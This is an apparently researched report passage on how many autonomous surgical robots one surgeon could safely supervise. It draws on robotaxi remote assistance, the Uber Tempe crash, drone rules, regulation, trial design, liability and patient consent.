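When one anaesthetist covers four rooms, the four patients have five clinicians between them, because each room also has a nurse anaesthetist. The nurse can give a drug or help the patient breathe while the anaesthetist is on the way. In overlapping surgery, junior surgeons stay for the whole operation. If a vessel starts to bleed, the junior surgeon can press on it, stop operating, call the senior surgeon and describe what happened.

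A trainee can also notice problems they weren't told to look for, such as tissue that feels wrong or an instrument that needs more force than usual. STAR could not detect that it had missed a stitch. The nurses and the anaesthetist in a robot's room would still see heavy bleeding on the screen and could stop the machine, but most of them could not continue the operation.

The senior surgeon's absence can be a problem even with trainees in the room. Pandit and colleagues cite a 2016 US Senate report that lists the risks, including surgeons dividing their attention for hours and being unable to return to the first patient when the team calls them.

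Trainees can be trusted to perform some operations unsupervised. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* compares 8,309 operations that trainees performed under supervision with 3,056 that they performed without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was practically the same, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. But hospitals presumably let the more capable trainees operate alone, and on the simpler fractures. These trainees had also spent years learning when to ask for help. The result is therefore little evidence that a surgeon can safely leave a robot unsupervised if it has learned to clip and cut but not to recognize when it needs help.

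A robot might be easier to supervise than a trainee in some ways, because it doesn't get tired and can record every movement. But a hospital can move a struggling trainee to easier cases after one bad day, whereas a flaw in a robot's policy might take hundreds of operations to show.

The evidence from overlapping surgery would apply most directly if every robot had a surgical trainee beside it who could take over. But a senior surgeon with capable trainees can already cover two rooms without robots. To save more of the surgeons' time than that, the robots would have to replace the trainees, whose presence probably made overlapping surgery as safe as it was.

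## What robotaxi and drone fleets show about remote supervision

Robotaxis and delivery drones work without a trained person on board, as surgical robots would have to if they replaced the trainees. One remote worker may support dozens of machines, far more than anyone has proposed for a surgeon, but the worker's job is usually much easier than a surgeon's would be.

### How a robotaxi gets help

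In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how people help their driverless vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists give a truck information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, gave more detail in its own letter to Markey. Its remote assistance works like this:

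1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it may have to drive around, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path. The advice takes "a matter of seconds" to arrive, on average.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what it senses, then accepts, delays or rejects it. One car put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
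5. The agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

The car usually resolves the question itself before the agent answers. Agents do not watch individual cars or groups of cars for problems.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the vehicle from a distance. Tesla told Markey that its operators may do this as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had never used it outside training. A safety driver, the third role, sits in the car, watches the road continuously and takes the wheel when necessary.

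Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote advice, because a car receiving advice continues to brake and steer by itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The typical one-way delay between a Waymo car and an agent is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines.

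### How many cars each assistant covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, though fewer are on the road. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 by October and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The company does not seem to have published a newer count of agents.

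The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often people help the vehicles, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. Waymo said only that its cars now make fewer requests per mile than before.

In 2023, Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, disclosed more about its remote assistance. Gizmodo reported that a Cruise car had a remote session every four to five miles, sessions took 2 to 4 percent of driving time, and there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Assistants answered more than 98 percent of sessions within 3 seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

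Cruise's figures suggest roughly how busy a remote assistant would be. If 15 cars each need help 2 percent of the time, the assistant is busy 30 percent of the time. If 20 cars each need help 4 percent of the time, that rises to 80 percent, above the 70 percent that researchers often use as a limit.

Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they requested help as often per mile as Cruise's did, each remote agent would get a request about every 48 seconds. The real rate is probably lower, but agents could manage even that rate if most requests took a few seconds to answer. A surgeon who needs 2 minutes per request could not keep up with one every 48 seconds.

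Waymo also benefits from a large pool of agents. The table shows how often a request has to wait when several people share one queue and each is busy 70 percent of the time. It uses a standard queueing formula and assumes that requests arrive at random and that anyone can answer any of them.

| People sharing the queue | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 22% |
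| 70 | 0.3% |

A fleet with 70 agents can keep each one as busy as a lone supervisor and still answer almost every request immediately. A hospital with one or two supervising surgeons would get little of this benefit. Surgeons at several hospitals could form a larger pool to answer questions remotely, but a surgeon who has to operate at the bedside can only help patients nearby.

### The safety driver in Tempe

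On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

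| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looked down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detected an object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it | Looked down |
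| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency, then suppressed its response for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. That is little time, since drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request.

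The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about a predictable human weakness. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and added a system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

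The software also made the driver's job harder. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also held back its emergency braking to limit false alarms and relied on the driver to act instead, but the alarm sounded too late for anyone to respond.

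Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. A simple automatic limit could have done more than the person supervising the car, which is a reason to keep a surgical robot's force and position limits independent of its main software.

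The safety driver had only one car to watch. A surgeon can't do the same job for four robots at once.

Waymo does not ask its remote agents to watch its cars, but this works only if a car can detect when it needs help. Uber's software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a remote agent to help. STAR had a similar weakness with missed stitches. Any surgical robot that may not detect a problem in time needs a surgeon to watch it throughout.

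### The San Francisco power cut

The opposite problem arose in San Francisco, where many cars requested help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic signals. At about 5 pm, requests to its remote agents rose well above their usual level and the agents took longer to answer, so some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

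The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that afternoon and evening. Over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Ordinary traffic, rather than dark signals, caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

Most of the cars evidently could cross a dark junction, and the delays came partly from confirmation requests that Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The requests had worked well in smaller power cuts. A hospital could make the same mistake with hold points, because an extra approval that causes almost no delay when a surgeon supervises one robot could cause a queue when the surgeon supervises four.

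The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge had delayed both remote assistance and the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Because the same surge can delay a service and its backup, a hospital should make sure that its backup surgeon doesn't depend on the same network, or the same busy person, as the supervising surgeon.

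Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the main question is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The same question applies to a surgical robot and a surgeon who is also supervising other robots.

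A surge in requests can quickly overwhelm even a large pool of agents. If the agents are normally busy 70 percent of the time and requests suddenly triple, work arrives 2.1 times as fast as they can do it. If they answer in strict order, a request made ten minutes into the surge waits 11 minutes, and the wait keeps growing until the surge ends or the cars stop sending requests.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A hospital could use a similar alert when two robots stop for the same reason within a few minutes, and delay the next operations until someone finds the cause. Waymo could also tell its cars to park, but a hospital can't suspend operations already under way.

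### One pilot and several drones

US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, still allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Companies that stage light shows get such waivers. One pilot can fly hundreds of drones at once in these shows, as when Intel flew 500 in Germany in 2016.

That pilot mainly had to decide whether the show should start, continue or stop, and could not have helped 500 drones one by one. Software had planned the drones' paths beforehand, over ground the organisers could keep clear. Later shows have used far more drones, but their ratios of drones to pilots are probably the least relevant to surgery.

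Drone delivery is a closer comparison, because each drone flies its own route over places where people live. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with an air-carrier certificate. Reliable figures are hard to find for how many drones one of their pilots supervises on a normal day.

The FAA wants to replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight with general rules called Part 108. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) summarises the proposal, under which each company would name an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and staff training. SkyTrade, which sells services to drone operators, says a flight would need a separate flight coordinator only where the manufacturer's instructions require one. Staffing would therefore depend partly on what the aircraft can do by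 itself.

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review in July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Its text was not public at the time. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* suggests that the decision will matter beyond drones because it is an early test of how regulators handle autonomous machines.

### What carries over to surgery

Safe stopping is the most important condition robotaxi companies try to meet. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, even if no specialist ever answers its request. A surgical robot should meet the same standard during any step when the surgeon may be with another patient, but it can't do so at every step of an operation.

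Even stopping a car is not always safe for everyone. The passengers in San Francisco could stay in the stopped car or get out, but the patient waiting for the ambulance could not avoid the delay. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car could mean moving another first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Patients whose robots have stopped would similarly compete for the same surgeon.

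The length of a safe wait also differs. A car parked out of traffic can wait for an hour, which is far too long for most patients in the middle of an operation. California's regulator counts a robotaxi stop as a reportable event if it lasts two minutes and the car needs outside help. In the earlier queue with one surgeon and four robots, 23 percent of requests would wait longer than two minutes.

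Robotaxi fleets gather more experience than surgical robots do, and similar problems recur more often. Waymo can train agents on recordings of real events and certify them for one type of question at a time. An agent can often answer without knowing anything about the car's journey so far, but a surgeon would usually need more context, such as the patient's anatomy, the earlier steps of the operation and what the robot has already cut.

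Cataract operations are probably similar enough for part of this approach to apply, and gallbladder operations less so. But rare dangers remain even when a task is familiar. Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and its software still could not handle someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The biggest difference is that Waymo's agents only give advice. Some of a supervising surgeon's work could also be advice, such as approving an instrument's path or identifying the cystic duct. For those decisions, a surgeon might be able to cover more robots than the earlier queue calculations suggest, because each answer could take seconds instead of minutes.

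A remote supervisor's advice has to be correct even when the machine can reject it. A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote agent had given the car incorrect information. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions, but this one went ahead. A surgical robot is even less likely to catch a surgeon's mistake about which duct to cut, since it would request help only if it could not tell the ducts apart itself.

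When remote advice is not enough, someone has to go to the machine. Waymo has field teams for this, and during the power cut firefighters and other emergency workers moved some of the cars. Most people who can drive could move a stopped car, but stopping a haemorrhage or repairing a torn lens capsule takes a surgeon. A hospital could copy Waymo's ratio of remote staff to cars only if it also had enough surgeons nearby to do the manual work.

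## Approval, responsibility and consent

No regulator in the United States or the European Union seems to have limited how many surgical robots one surgeon may supervise. Device regulators assess the robot, while courts decide whether people or companies are liable after an injury. The only numerical limit comes from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which caps how many simultaneous operations it will pay one doctor to cover.

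### How the FDA treats surgical robots

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to Lee and colleagues, it puts all surgical robots in Class II, for moderate risk, following a precedent it set in 1993 with a robot that held a camera. Manufacturers used the 510(k) route for 44 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted. In this route, the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without testing it on patients. For the other five robots, manufacturers used the De Novo route, which is for devices that have no equivalent.

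A manufacturer would have trouble proving that a robot that chooses its own movements is equivalent to a da Vinci. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that the FDA will put the most autonomous robots in Class III, which requires premarket approval, the most demanding route. The lasers that reshape the cornea in LASIK have already gone through it. Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between each new device and the one before add up to a large difference from the original. The same could happen with supervision if one company gets clearance for a surgeon supervising from the next room and another then cites that clearance for a surgeon supervising two rooms.

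The FDA would probably examine the number of robots per surgeon only if the manufacturer made it part of the intended use, for example with instructions that allow one trained surgeon to supervise up to three robots. If the instructions don't mention a number, a hospital could choose its own, because the FDA generally regulates what companies sell and leaves medical practice to doctors. It would be safer for the FDA to require a number.

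Software that changes after approval also poses a difficulty. In a white paper for SAGES, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe the FDA's solution, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will retrain and update the software. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

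For shared supervision, the plan would also need to limit how often the robot needs help. Suppose an update makes the robot more accurate but halves the time it works alone, from 10 minutes to 5. In the earlier queue with four robots, the surgeon's utilisation would rise from 60 to 85 percent, which could make the arrangement unsafe even if the update met every accuracy target.

### Human oversight in European law

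In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies check most higher-risk devices against the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation's highest risk class, Class III, includes treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. A robot that uses its own images to decide where to cut could well fall into this class. The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, so a company selling robots designed to share one supervising surgeon would have to plan for the surgeon arriving late from another patient.

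Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A separate article requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

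A court could read "effectively" as a limit on the number of robots, since a surgeon who can't reach the fourth patient in time isn't effectively overseeing that robot. But the Act sets no maximum number of robots. It does require a minimum number of people for software that identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature. At least two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

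The duty does not yet apply to surgical robots. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

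More changes are possible before then, because the EU is also revising its device regulation. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's December 2025 proposal.

### Medicare's limits on absent doctors

Medicare's payment rules are more specific because officials wrote them for doctors who cover several rooms. A teaching surgeon who works with trainees has to meet these conditions:

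- The surgeon is present for the critical portions of each operation and immediately available for the rest.
- The critical portions of two operations do not overlap.
- While the surgeon is busy in the second room, another qualified surgeon is ready to help in the first.
- If three operations run at once, Medicare doesn't pay the surgeon's fee for any of them.

Medicare also sets conditions for an anaesthetist who directs up to four cases at once. The anaesthetist must examine each patient, prescribe the anaesthetic plan, take part in its most demanding moments, check on the patient often, stay available for emergencies and provide care afterwards. A qualified person must carry out the rest of the plan. Medicare pays the anaesthetist half the usual fee for each case, and less for more than four. While directing several cases, the anaesthetist ordinarily can't treat anyone else, except briefly,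 such as in an emergency nearby.

If Medicare treated surgical robots like trainees, one surgeon could supervise two, with a second surgeon on call. If it treated them like nurse anaesthetists, one surgeon could supervise four, but the limit on other work would be a problem. It allows only brief exceptions, and a surgeon who takes over a difficult operation may be occupied for 40 minutes.

| Rule | Limit on the number | Does it address one surgeon with several robots? |
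|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | None | Only if the intended use includes it |
| FDA change control plan | None | Only if the plan limits requests for help |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | None | Indirectly, through errors in use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None, but oversight must be effective | Indirectly, from August 2028 |
| Medicare, teaching surgeons | Two operations | No; it covers surgeons with trainees |
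| Medicare, anaesthetists | Four cases | No; it covers anaesthetists with qualified staff |

Medicare's limits are conditions of payment, not evidence that two or four is a safe number. They still matter to hospitals, because the lawsuit that led to the $14.6 million settlement over overlapping surgery in Boston accused the hospital of improper billing. Most cataract patients in the US are old enough for Medicare, so whether Medicare decides that a surgeon "performed" an operation from another room could determine whether the arrangement makes financial sense.

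### What a trial has to show

SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its bench attempts, but so few attempts cannot rule out a substantial failure rate. A robot that fails at a rate *f* has a (1 − *f*)⁸ chance of succeeding eight times in a row. This chance drops to 5 percent when *f* is 31 percent, so the trial shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 31 percent. For larger trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact formula.

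That rule gives the earlier figure of about 1,000 operations without an injury to rule out a bile duct injury rate above 0.3 percent. But even a very good robot could easily fail such a trial. If it injured 1 patient in 1,000, a third of the usual rate, it would have only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A larger trial can allow a few injuries and still keep the upper bound at 0.3 percent:

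| Injuries allowed | Operations needed | Chance that a robot with a 0.1% injury rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 | About 1,600 | 53% |
| 2 | About 2,100 | 65% |
| 4 | About 3,050 | 81% |

Cataract surgery would be easier to test because tears in the back of the lens capsule are more common, occurring in roughly 1 in 100 routine operations. About 300 operations without a tear would show that the robot's rate was lower.

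A trial's safety results apply only to the conditions it tested. If one surgeon watches one robot and catches all its mistakes, 1,000 patients may go home unharmed, but this shows only that the robot is safe with a dedicated surgeon. If the surgeon were supervising four robots, the same mistakes might go uncaught. The trial should therefore record every intervention and have independent surgeons judge what would have happened if help had come one, three or five minutes later.

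Each ratio of robots to surgeons needs its own test. The cleanest design would randomly assign patients to dedicated or shared supervision, with the same robot and surgeons throughout, so that any difference comes from the sharing. The trial would need about 16,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of injuries from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, so it should also measure waiting times, late takeovers and the surgeon's awareness of each patient.

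A simulator can present rare emergencies as often as needed. If teams handled all of 60 simulated emergencies in time, their failure rate in those scenarios would probably be below 5 percent. Some tests should have two patients deteriorate at once, because this cannot happen in a trial with one robot.

### Loosening supervision in stages

IDEAL, published in 2009, is a framework for introducing new surgical operations gradually. Its stages are idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study, and a later version for devices adds a preclinical stage. IDEAL does not set supervision ratios, so the last column of this table is a suggestion.

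| IDEAL stage | Purpose | Possible supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Test on the bench, in simulators and in animals | Several simulated patients per surgeon, with planted failures |
| Idea | Try it in the first few patients | One surgeon per robot, ready at the controls |
| Development | Refine the method in small groups | One surgeon per robot, who approves every irreversible action |
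| Exploration | Agree on suitable patients and measures across hospitals | One surgeon for two robots, with another surgeon free to help |
| Assessment | Compare with current practice, ideally in a randomised trial | Dedicated against shared supervision |
| Long-term study | Look for rare and late harm | The tested ratio, with a return to closer supervision if results worsen |

Polaris, with ten human operations, would be near the start of this sequence. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a miniature gynaecological robot, not yet built, that would navigate by itself but need a physician's approval before removing tissue or placing an implant. This approval rule would suit the early stages. The ten experts interviewed for the paper wanted physician supervision and rigorous safety testing before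 any clinical use.

Outside surgery, Utah is already loosening supervision in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the stages:

1. For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
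2. For 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments and does not treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

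The pilot is a useful model for surgery because it has a narrow task, a fixed end date and a known number of patients at each stage. But surgery would need many more patients, because a hundred without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors was below 3 percent. Reviewing a decision the next day can also stop a patient from using the wrong cream, but it can't undo a cut bile duct. Irreversible surgical steps should stay at the first stage until there is far stronger evidence.

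A hospital should also base its move to the next stage on good results, not on reaching a planned number of patients. Another Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a plan for physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a sample of about 10 percent. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that physicians were still authorising every request in November 2026. The state's medical licensing board had recommended in April suspending the programme pending discussion.

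*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes granting autonomy separately for each combination of task and action, instead of to the whole system. Each combination would have a safety case, a written argument that links what the system may do to evidence from the place where it will do it. If the supporting conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce or suspend the system's authority. A gallbladder robot might bag the organ by itself but need approval for each clip, and it could lose some autonomy after a software update.

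Utah may soon define what counts as approval. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law from November 2026 that would require a clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Review would not count if the action goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, or if the clinician has too many outputs to judge or too little time or information to judge them.

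If the draft law covered surgical robots, Devgan's pause button would fail the first test, and an overloaded surgeon's approval at a hold point would fail the second. The hospital could then use the robot only under a temporary agreement with the state. The draft has no bill number yet and may change, but it is the only rule here that directly addresses supervisor overload.

### Who is liable when the surgeon was with another patient

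Suppose a surgeon covering four robots has taken over from the robot in room A to stop serious bleeding. The robot in room C then stops and raises an alarm. By the time the surgeon arrives six minutes later, the patient has an injury that quicker help would have prevented. No court seems to have decided such a case. The SAGES white paper does not discuss one either, but its account of liability suggests how the patient's lawyer might argue.

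**The surgeon.** According to Hashimoto and colleagues, surgeons generally accept responsibility as "captain of the ship", and courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame their tools. But courts judge a surgeon by what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done, and leaving the patient in room A could have been worse. The lawyer would have a better argument that the surgeon was negligent earlier, by agreeing to cover four rooms without a backup or accepting a patient unsuitable for the robot.

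Hospitals have to choose suitable systems, maintain them and monitor their performance. In this case, the hospital also chose the number of robots per surgeon, the schedule and the backup. In the earlier queue with four robots, 8 percent of requests waited more than five minutes, so a hospital could hardly argue that a six-minute delay was unforeseeable.

A robot's manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn users of its limits. A plaintiff could argue that the alarm came too late, that the robot could not hold tissue safely for as long as the manual specified, or that the company exaggerated how many robots one surgeon could supervise. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought it.

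The hospital seems the strongest target for a liability claim if staffing caused the delay, and the manufacturer if the robot gave too little warning. Holding the surgeon solely responsible would give the hospital and manufacturer little reason to choose a safer ratio of robots to surgeons. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. After Uber's self-driving car crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

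The route to market could also affect who pays when a patient is harmed. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. Devices cleared through 510(k) generally lack this protection. If the FDA moved autonomous robots to Class III, patients would get a better-tested robot but might find it harder to sue its maker. A manufacturer's contract may also require the hospital to cover the manufacturer's losses. In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

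Utah's draft would treat anyone who controls an autonomous system as a health care provider, and an injured patient could recover full damages from any of them. Control includes the practical ability to disable the system. Nonalgorithmic points out that this definition might cover the hospital, and it might equally cover a surgeon who has a stop button.

*Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* identifies the difficulty of telling human error from device malfunction as a central problem for courts. A hospital should therefore log when each alarm sounded, when the surgeon saw it, what else the surgeon was doing and who controlled the instruments.

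Those logs could also count against the surgeon. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73 percent did when an AI had flagged the bleed. When they also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 49 percent. In the earlier alarm example, only one alarm in 22 was real, so a surgeon who had dismissed a real one would want the jury to know how many were false.

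### What patients expect

The best evidence on patients' views comes from interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* reports that 56 percent were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot does some of the work by itself. A little under half were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14 percent were highly willing to let it make decisions that could cause a disability.

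All 50 expected their surgeon to be physically present, so supervision from another room or another city would not meet that expectation. However, *From the operating room to the cloud* (2026) predicts that remote surgeons will become supervisors as robots take over more tasks. One man favoured the robot because he had once been fifth or sixth on a surgeon's list for the day and worried about fatigue. "I just need the full attention," he said. A surgeon supervising four robots might be less tired but could not give him their full attention.

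Some patients, including a woman who had travelled four hours for her operation, saw a benefit for places with few surgeons. People who would otherwise wait months or travel far might accept a surgeon in the next room, but the interviews did not test that choice. The sample was small and came from one hospital, and fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers approached took part.

The researchers asked which of 18 topics patients would need to know about before deciding:

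| Topic | Patients who wanted to know |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robotic surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that the robot works | 78% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How many times this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| Payments from the surgeon or hospital to the robot's maker | 22% |

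The 18 topics did not include whether the surgeon would be responsible for other patients at the same time. The American College of Surgeons already expects surgeons to tell patients about overlapping operations, and the case for telling them when one surgeon is supervising several robots is at least as strong. Many of the patients compared the robot to a trainee, and they would also want to know about a trainee's part in an operation.

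For shared supervision, the surgeon would have to explain:

- which steps the robot will do, and for which of them the surgeon will be in the room;
- how many other patients the surgeon will cover, and where the surgeon will be;
- who will stay with the patient, and whether that person can control bleeding or finish the operation;
- how long help could take, and who comes if two patients need the surgeon at once;
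- how the robot's current software has performed at this supervision ratio, and how much experience the surgeon has with it;
- whether the patient can have a surgeon who stays throughout, and how much longer the wait would be.

The consent conversation should take place well before the day of surgery, while the patient can still choose another surgeon or hospital. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest formal certification for surgeons who use particular AI tools, and argue that a surgeon who lacks certification and doesn't disclose this could breach the duty of informed consent. A hospital could similarly certify surgeons to supervise a specific number of robots.

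A signed consent form would not protect a hospital that had chosen an unsafe ratio of robots to surgeons. Patients can accept the unavoidable risks of an operation, but Hashimoto and colleagues note that failing to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks may still be negligence.
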